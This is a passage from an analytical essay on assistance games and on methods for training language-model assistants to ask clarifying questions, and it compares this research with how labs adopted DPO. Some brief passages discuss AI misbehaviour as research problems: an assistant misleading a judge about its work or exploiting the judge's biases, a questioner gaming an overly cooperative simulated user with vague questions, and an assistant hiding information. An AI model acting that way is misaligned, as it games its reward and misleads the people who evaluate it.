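If θ is a set of tests for a program, the developer could hide some of them from the simulated user as well.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect this training to make the assistant ask more questions, especially about tasks that nobody could describe in a message or two. They also expect it to deceive less, and hidden tests would give it a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

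The judge is a weak point when there are no tests to run. It has the task description, so the assistant can't mislead it about what the user wanted, but could still mislead it about the quality of the work. To guard against this, Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on the scores of two language models and tested them with three others, since an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of whichever judge trains it.

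Frontier labs could already carry out every part of this method. They train models on long interactions, they have language models that can play users and judges, and they have records of real chats to draw tasks from. Suh and colleagues used a very similar method at a university. They obtained the hidden goals by having a language model summarise what each user in a public collection of chats had wanted. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the real chats.

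Building θ from a summary of a chat leaves out anything the user wanted but didn't reveal in the chat. In creative writing, role play and editing, the assistant trained against the simulator fitted to real messages met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained against a role-playing model. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because those tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on problem-solving. A lab that concentrated on mathematics and code would therefore have seen little benefit from the method.

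They used an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no search and no separate prediction of the goal. In Minecraft, an ordinary method had produced nearly useless assistants. The results probably differed because a language model can already guess well what people want before this training begins, whereas the Minecraft network had to learn to guess from scratch.

### Weighing a question against an answer

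Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the assistance game without training anything. Their program, REVOIR, runs on top of an existing language model and plans each reply as a move in the game. Their version suits conversation well because reading and writing messages reduces the shared reward, and because the user may be able to correct the assistant after it has acted. Earlier methods for training models to ask questions were generally based on the assumption that the conversation ended once the assistant gave an answer.

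Exact planning is impossible when goals and actions can be any piece of text, so REVOIR approximates it:

1. **Guess.** The language model writes several descriptions of what the user might want. In one test it wrote five.
2. **Weight.** The model rates how well each guess fits the conversation so far. The weighted guesses are the program's belief about θ.
3. **Value acting.** The model drafts an answer or a plan, scores it against every guess and averages the scores by weight. The program subtracts the cost to the user and, if corrections are possible, adds what a second attempt would be worth.
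4. **Value asking.** The model drafts several questions. For each one it imagines a user with one of the guessed intents, writes that user's answer, revises the weights and works out how well it could then act.
5. **Decide.** The program asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

In symbols, the value of asking is

V(ask) = E[V(act after the answer)] − C(question) − C(answer)

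where E is the average over the answers the user might give and C is the cost of a message.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks an assistant for a one-page summary of a long report for the company's board. The assistant has three guesses about what the summary should cover and can write three drafts, which it scores from 0 to 1.

| Guess | Weight | Draft on finances | Draft on risks | General draft |
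|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Risks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bit of everything | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

If the assistant has to act now, it should write the general draft, even though that draft matches the least likely guess. If it first asks what the board cares about, it can write a perfect draft worth 1. If the question and answer together reduce that value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

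The assistant could also ask whether the board will read the summary on paper or on a screen. It would learn something new about the user, but the answer would not change the draft, so this question is worth only 0.68 − 0.1 = 0.58. A program that asked whatever reduced its uncertainty most might waste the user's time on this question.

Now suppose the user can reject a wrong draft and explain what was wrong, which lowers the value of the result by 0.15. Writing the financial draft straight away is then better than asking first. Half the time the draft is right and worth 1, and otherwise the corrected version is worth 0.85, for an average of 0.925. This would be a bad plan if the assistant had to email its first draft to the board, because the user couldn't correct it beforehand.

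### What REVOIR achieved

In one of the two tests, set in a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to prepare something like an omelette for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Its score was the share of preferences it satisfied. With examples of some users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR scored 59% for those users and 56% for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions had scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR scored about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

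The other test used ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on that and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning agents, which reason in text before they reply but keep no explicit belief about the user. They ran one based on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it hardly ever asked for clarification, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The extra reasoning seemed to go mostly into composing a better answer, and little into checking whether the question was clear. Training on problems with checkable answers could teach this habit, because it never rewards asking the user a question. The tested models were small, so the strongest current models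 may behave differently.

These results come from simulated users. People who checked samples of the simulator's decisions agreed with 72 of 89, but nobody has yet tested whether REVOIR helps real users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

Shah doubted assistance games on the grounds that engineers can't write uncertainty about goals into a program found by training. REVOIR instead puts that uncertainty in a readable outer program, where a developer can inspect the list of guesses about goals and their weights. But the language model inside that program still supplies the guesses, weights and scores. If the model is consistently wrong about what people want, the outer program will plan around the wrong goals.

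### Simpler ways to get a model to ask

A developer can get some of this behaviour from a prompt alone. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence in their next action and for how incomplete the user's request seemed. An agent asked for clarification whenever the incompleteness score passed a threshold. Half of the test tasks were deliberately vague, and the measure of success combined the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of vague tasks it caught. On household tasks, averaged over five language models, using separate scores improved this measure by 73% over a baseline that reported a single confidence score.

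The threshold does not depend on the stakes. An agent that is equally unsure about the colour of a shirt and the recipient of a bank transfer will ask about both or neither. An agent using REVOIR's calculation would ask about the transfer and might guess the colour.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models planning problems in which the user had goals the models did not know about. None of the models asked a question until told to, and telling them to ask greatly improved the results in some of the five kinds of problem. But the original prompts had requested an immediate answer, so this is weak evidence of what the same models would do in an open conversation.

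### Training models to ask

Several groups have trained models to ask questions by rewarding them for what happens later in a conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards replies that lead to good outcomes. In a study with 201 people, the method raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

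*SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a model with a simulated partner on programming and web design. In the published examples, untrained models asked a few sensible questions and then answered too soon, while the trained model waited until it had the information it needed. In design tasks, it learned to show a rough version first, collect broad feedback and leave the fine changes until the end. As in the invented example, a draft that the user can correct takes the place of a question.

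Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test with people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They chose image generation because very detailed descriptions of pictures exist. A language model split each description into separate details, hid up to 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as the sort of short request a person might make. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included. Because the researchers began with a complete goal and removed parts of it, they knew exactly what the user had left unsaid, which they could not have learned from a summary of a real chat.

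When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so almost all of the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

In the user study, 76 participants each looked at pictures and tried to get the assistant to reproduce them, answering up to 15 questions per picture and stopping whenever they liked. They answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, the final images were also slightly closer to the originals, and each round took about a minute and a half less. But its questions and the participants' answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more words in total, and answering fewer questions did not necessarily take less effort.

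This training taught the model what to ask but not when to stop, since the number of questions was fixed and asking carried no penalty. When the model could choose how many questions to ask simulated users, it usually stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. In a full assistance game, the same reward would cover both what to ask and when to stop.

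### A simulator that was too helpful

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to sit beside a customer-service agent and ask the customer questions when something was unclear. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability that the model gave to the customer's true goal:

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

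Here L is the length of the goal in tokens, the pieces of words that language models read. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange some trainers. Asking for a payment method revealed a gift card number, which was part of the true goal, and earned a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange again revealed nothing new and earned −0.05.

In early experiments, the simulated customer was so cooperative that the model earned high reward without learning to work out what was missing. The model kept asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the simulator revealed the next part of the goal each time. Deng and colleagues fixed this with a stricter simulator, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" and gave details only when the question was specific.

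The fault lay in the human model. Vague questions were the best way to get information from that simulator, so a reward based on the final result would probably have taught the same habit. This is the same failure, in conversation, as an assistant that works perfectly with its training partner and badly with everyone else. The strict simulator is also a guess about people, and it probably errs the other way, since a real customer asked whether there is anything else will sometimes remember something.

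Making the simulated user more difficult does not reliably help either. Pranav and colleagues trained one version of their assistant with users who lost patience partway through, and it did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) similarly reports that tool-using agents whose training included users who left out information served such users no better than agents trained with forthcoming ones. One possible explanation is that an assistant learns less about which questions work when the user often fails to answer. So making a simulator more realistic in one respect does not always make it better for training, although Suh and colleagues found that fitting the simulator to real messages helped a great deal.

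With the strict simulator, Deng and colleagues' questioner asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate of five customer-service agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gain was small partly because the agents had problems other than not knowing the goal. Giving one of the weaker agents the customer's full wishes at the start raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%. The questions helped stronger agents more, by 4.3 and 6.4 points for the two best. These differences are rough because there were only 165 test tasks, but the pattern makes sense, since misunderstood instructions should account for a larger share of failures as agents get better at carrying instructions out.

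### Helping without guessing the goal

In another line of work, the assistant has no belief about the person's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that an assistant should instead increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions influence what happens next. Assistants with this objective helped simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked and in simple grid worlds.

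*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of a program. It defined empowerment as the mutual information between the programmer's next action and the text that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the rest of the program from that action. Typing routine code has low empowerment because it is predictable. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

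They built the training examples by taking existing programs, cutting them at random points and asking a language model how predictable the next stretch was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

With η at 0.32, the continuation has to be at least 80% likely as a whole. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.55, so the assistant stops after the third token. The method needs no ratings, simulated user or description of the goal.

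Eighteen programmers compared this assistant, set to a much looser threshold, with the same model without the training, whose suggestions were capped in length, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. It made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. But the comparison assistant was fairly weak, and all the tasks were competitive programming problems, which are much tidier than most software.

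The method avoids two of the hardest parts of an assistance game, writing a prior over goals and building a simulated user, but it treats every unpredictable choice alike. A variable's name may be as hard to predict as the decision to delete a customer's records, and the assistant has no way to detect that only the deletion matters. The assistant may also complete a common mistake with confidence.

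*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to the simulation and shows that an assistant trained to empower its user can reduce the bystander's control over events, even in very simple settings. An ordinary two-player assistance game also doesn't account for bystanders.

### Adopted, rediscovered or cited

These projects look alike, but they have different relationships to the 2016 model.

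| Work | Connection with assistance games | Where the authors work |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Define their problem as an assistance game and plan with its mathematics | Universities in Singapore and Oxford, and a Singapore research agency |
| Ellis and colleagues | Call empowerment a special case, but keep no belief about the goal | Berkeley and Princeton |
| Suh and colleagues | Build nearly the same game, in the ordinary terms of reinforcement learning, and cite *AssistanceZero* | Berkeley |
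| Pranav and colleagues | Build a similar game from older work on the value of information, without citing CIRL or *AssistanceZero* | BITS Pilani, MIT and Dartmouth |
| Deng and colleagues | Start from the statistics of designing experiments, again without citing either | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, its Guangzhou campus and Jilin University |

Only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues clearly adopted the assistance-game framework. Pranav and colleagues reached a similar approach by a different route. The idea of valuing information by how much it improves a decision goes back to the 1960s, and their sources include a 2002 paper that treated learning someone's preferences as a POMDP, 14 years before CIRL. Similar mathematics is poor evidence of influence, since both lines of work could have drawn it from this earlier research.

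The research models of Suh and colleagues and of Pranav and colleagues both reached the highest grade under the standard set out at the start. Each assistant interacted with a user whose goal it could not observe, and its reward depended on that goal over the whole interaction. Neither group presented its work as solving an assistance game. A lab could train a commercial model the same way without using the term, even if its engineers had never read the 2016 paper.

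Microsoft researchers helped develop *CollabLLM*, and Meta researchers worked with Berkeley on *SWEET-RL*. Dragan co-wrote *AssistanceZero* and the paper by Ellis and colleagues while leading safety work at Google DeepMind, but both papers list only her Berkeley affiliation. People at companies that train large models evidently know how to train an assistant with a user whose goal is hidden from it, but none of these papers describes doing so for a model that the public uses.

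## Comparing the routes from academic research to lab practice

Research can reach a deployed model by at least five routes, and the table scores assistance games on each.

| Route | What would have to happen | What would show it | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Engineers take a design choice from a paper | A lab credits the paper for a step in its training | DeepMind papers cite CIRL but credit it with no training step |
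| Trained people | Someone who knows the idea gains a say over training and uses it there | That person or a colleague traces a change in training to the idea | Two contributors lead safety work at Google DeepMind, with no such change made public |
| Fit with existing training | Engineers swap the method in for one step, and results improve | A model report names the method and compares it with the old one | Poor until language models could play users, and no known model report names it |
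| Shared code or benchmarks | A lab runs the code, or trains its models to do better on the test | The lab publishes scores and the changes it made to raise them | The most ambitious test is building houses in Minecraft, with no known use by a lab |
| Public or policy argument | Customers or a regulator demand something, and the lab trains for it | A rule or public commitment, then a documented change | Russell reached tens of millions of people, with no known effect on training |

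Citations, staff and public argument all spread knowledge of an idea, but someone inside the company still has to turn it into a change in training. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things:

- whether the method solves a problem they care about
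- whether it makes the model worse at anything else
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how hard it is to build into the existing code

He says academics often overlook the side effects, and few people think about the last item. A filter that only reads the model's text is fairly easy to add, but a new architecture affects almost every team. He advises safety researchers to offer finished code instead of asking busy engineers to write it.

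Nanda also said that Shah, his manager, has been very influential in making Google DeepMind safer, largely as a technical adviser whom decision-makers trust. This is a colleague's opinion, but it suggests that trained people can matter a lot inside a lab. Shah has used his influence mostly for ideas other than assistance games.

### What DPO replaced

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a useful comparison because it also came from a university, but labs took it up quickly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it at Stanford in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

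In RLHF's reinforcement learning stage, the language model repeatedly generates new answers for the reward model to score, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. DPO skips that stage and the separate reward model, and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that people compared.

It can do this because of a mathematical shortcut:

1. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty.
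2. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Read backwards, the same formula gives an answer's score as β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt.
4. In the usual model of human choice, only the difference between two scores matters, so the shared term cancels.

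The language model's own probabilities can therefore do the work of a reward model. If people preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Here π is the probability the current model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Training gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

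Suppose training has made A about 22,000 times more likely relative to B than it was at the start. With β at 0.1, a common setting, this gives A a one-point lead and a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Small changes to each token can produce such a large ratio because an answer has many tokens. If A has 200 tokens, making each one about 5% more likely is enough, even if B's probability stays the same.

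A lab that already used RLHF could try this with few changes. It could keep its comparisons, its starting model and most of its ordinary fine-tuning code. The new loss took about ten lines of code, and a failed trial would waste only a few training runs.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO directly with the reinforcement learning method that labs were using. They had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better 61% of the time, and those from standard reinforcement learning better 57% of the time at that method's best setting. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time. The largest model in these experiments had only six billion parameters, so the results didn't show whether DPO would work at the scale of a commercial model.

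### From Stanford to Llama 3

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces how DPO spread. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, and researchers needed a few months to find settings that worked, especially a surprisingly low learning rate. Zephyr-β, the first popular model trained with DPO, followed in October. Later models included Tülu 2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 and Meta's Llama 3.

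Meta described its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 14 months after the DPO paper. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford experiments. Meta also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is the kind of evidence needed for the table, because Meta named an outside method and explained why it chose that method over the alternative.

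Even with DPO, Meta still trained a reward model in each of six rounds and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 draft answers for fine-tuning. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so a model can lower the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. To counter this, Meta added a term to the loss that helps keep the preferred answer likely.

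### DPO in 2026

DPO is still used, but it is no longer the obvious choice for the strongest models. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists four model families from the second half of 2025 that used DPO or a close variant: Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2. He notes that it rarely comes up at the frontier and concludes that it leads to a solid model, "but not to the best model". He thinks most labs have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance.

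Lambert has worked on Tülu and Olmo, so he knows the method well, but he presents his account of its current role as hypotheses. His textbook reports that in several controlled comparisons, reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO. He expects the gap to last because labs are investing heavily in reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

Some models do not need preference data in their final training stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in that stage, so the model could be trained without a reward model, which might have added noise. Image generation is different because no program can check whether a picture is good. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports on leading image generators and finds that developers have settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning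 method that compares several attempts at the same task, for the last stage.

### What the contrast isolates

| | DPO | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Stanford, 2023 | Berkeley, 2016 |
| Data needed | Comparisons that labs already had | Hidden goals and a realistic simulated user |
| What changes in training | The loss function | The reward, the training partner and the length of the interaction |
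| Comparison with RLHF | In the first paper | Missing from *AssistanceZero*, nine years after the first paper |
| Use in a major company's model | Llama 3, among others, within 14 months | None known after ten years |

The labs readily used trust region policy optimisation, which also came from Berkeley, because it met a need they already had. Academic origin therefore does not explain the difference.

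Fit is harder to separate from the effort of running a trial, because DPO did well on both and assistance games did badly on both. A company trying an assistance game has to collect realistic goals, build a simulated user, choose a judge and then check the result with real people. Some of the techniques involved are more familiar than they used to be. Meta, for example, used Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of planning that *AssistanceZero* uses, to generate Llama 3 training examples for the hardest reasoning problems.

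Meta also had people hold conversations with its models, averaging about four turns, and choose between two replies at each turn. The raters were also the users, which is closer to an assistance game than having an outsider judge a finished answer. But Meta split each conversation into one example per turn and trained on the choice between replies. It already had much of the data needed to reward the outcome of a whole conversation, and used it in a way that fitted the existing method.

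A method that fits well and is easy to try may still not be adopted. Lambert points out that SLiC-HF was technically the first modern method of DPO's type, but it didn't catch on. He gives no single reason and says that it is always difficult to work out why researchers adopt one method over another.

Labs sometimes adopt methods that are expensive to implement. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs far more infrastructure than DPO, but labs built that infrastructure because the method produced much better reasoning models. Labs probably test an idea sooner when it is easy to try, but whether they keep it depends on measured improvement. For assistance games, the lack of evidence of commercial benefit is now probably a bigger obstacle than the expense.

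Timing also helped DPO. It appeared when many groups outside the largest companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF, so it solved a problem they already had. CIRL appeared before there were useful chatbots to train. The two cases differ in too many ways to establish a cause, particularly since DPO was chosen for comparison because it succeeded.

The comparison with DPO is also unfair to assistance games in one respect, because DPO pursues the same goal as RLHF with less compute, while an assistance game changes the goal. Labs can improve one step of a fixed training process much more easily than they can rethink what the whole process is for. Safety researchers who copied DPO's success might therefore reduce the compute that current training needs without making it much safer.

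### Evidence on how labs take up research

There seems to be no systematic study of how labs adopt outside safety research. The available work mostly measures other things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, finds that Google DeepMind's research on generative AI has more citations than that of the top four academic institutions combined. These citation counts don't show which academic methods Google DeepMind has used.

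Companies' own statements are not much more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's commitment to fund academic work on alignment and to borrow from work that universities present at safety conferences. Amazon names research centres and award programmes in the commitment, but no technique it has borrowed.

Some methods reach labs quickly. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which describes using several very recent methods of reading a model's internal activity to search for misaligned behaviour. A lab can run such methods on a model it has already trained, so they are easier to try than a new training objective. Using them only for testing, however, would not meet the strict standard for adoption.

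Nanda's account suggests that good ideas from outside can stall because large companies do not have people whose whole job is to look for missed opportunities, so a useful change may wait until someone pushes for it. Outsiders also lack access to private tests and cannot easily check side effects on normal traffic. He thinks outsiders should aim to convince a lab's safety team that an idea is worth developing, and he praises the research organisations Redwood and METR for talking to lab staff throughout a project.

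*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If so, arguments to the public and policymakers may matter more than their poor record with assistance games suggests. For instance, a regulator could require a company to show that its agents ask before taking consequential actions, but let the company choose the training method.

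All of this evidence is biased towards influence that leaves a written record. Meta published its use of DPO, so anyone can date it. If a former Berkeley researcher persuaded colleagues in a meeting to reward a model for asking a question, there might be no public trace. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites limited anecdotal evidence that labs leave some safety research unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that even when a company publishes the behaviour it wants, outsiders cannot check how its private training data led to the finished model's behaviour.

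A better study would sample outside safety papers and survey lab staff about which ones they had read, tried or dropped. The dropped ideas would be especially informative, because model reports rarely mention them.

### Research that labs do not use

Academic work can be valuable even if no lab adopts it, for example by training researchers. Working on assistance games helped launch the careers of several people who now do other safety work, and Chan thinks this was the main effect of his own paper. But another topic might have trained them equally well. Nanda has supervised about 50 people over four years, mostly in a different field, and around seven now do important work at frontier companies. Assistance games therefore deserve credit only for teaching what another hard problem would not have.

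The better case for assistance games is that they made problems precise. The idea that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off is appealing but hard to test in words. Once Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had written it as a game, others could work out how much human error the argument tolerates and show that a well-meaning assistant might still hide information. Those results would be useful to a company that wants its models to check with users when unsure, however it trains them. They also gave researchers good reasons not to rely on the original argument for safety.

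Lambert, an RLHF practitioner, argues that RLHF borrowed the tools of reinforcement learning without the guarantees, which assume a fixed, known reward. He finds it odd that RLHF almost never uses inverse reinforcement learning in practice, since the two are closely related in theory. Assistance games are one of the few areas where researchers have worked through what happens when a machine must act without knowing the reward.

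Unused research can also give labs an alternative to turn to later. Labs are moving towards agents that work with people over long periods, where a good result depends more on what the user wanted than on any single reply. According to Nanda, when a safety problem becomes urgent, companies usually add more training examples and have little interest in less proven methods. He doubts that this would work for deception, and wants alternatives ready beforehand. That is a good argument for continuing some research with no immediate use, and Nanda thinks part of the field should work on projects that may take five years or more to become useful.

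He is much less patient with safety research that has no path to making systems do what people want. Proofs about toy games could be that kind of research if nobody connects them to a real assistant. An option is little use if a lab would need years to adopt it, so working code, realistic simulated users and direct comparisons probably do more than further citations to keep assistance games available to labs.

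Universities cannot run those comparisons at full scale. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. But Rafailov and colleagues got the labs' attention with models of up to six billion parameters, and a university could compare an assistance game with RLHF at that size.
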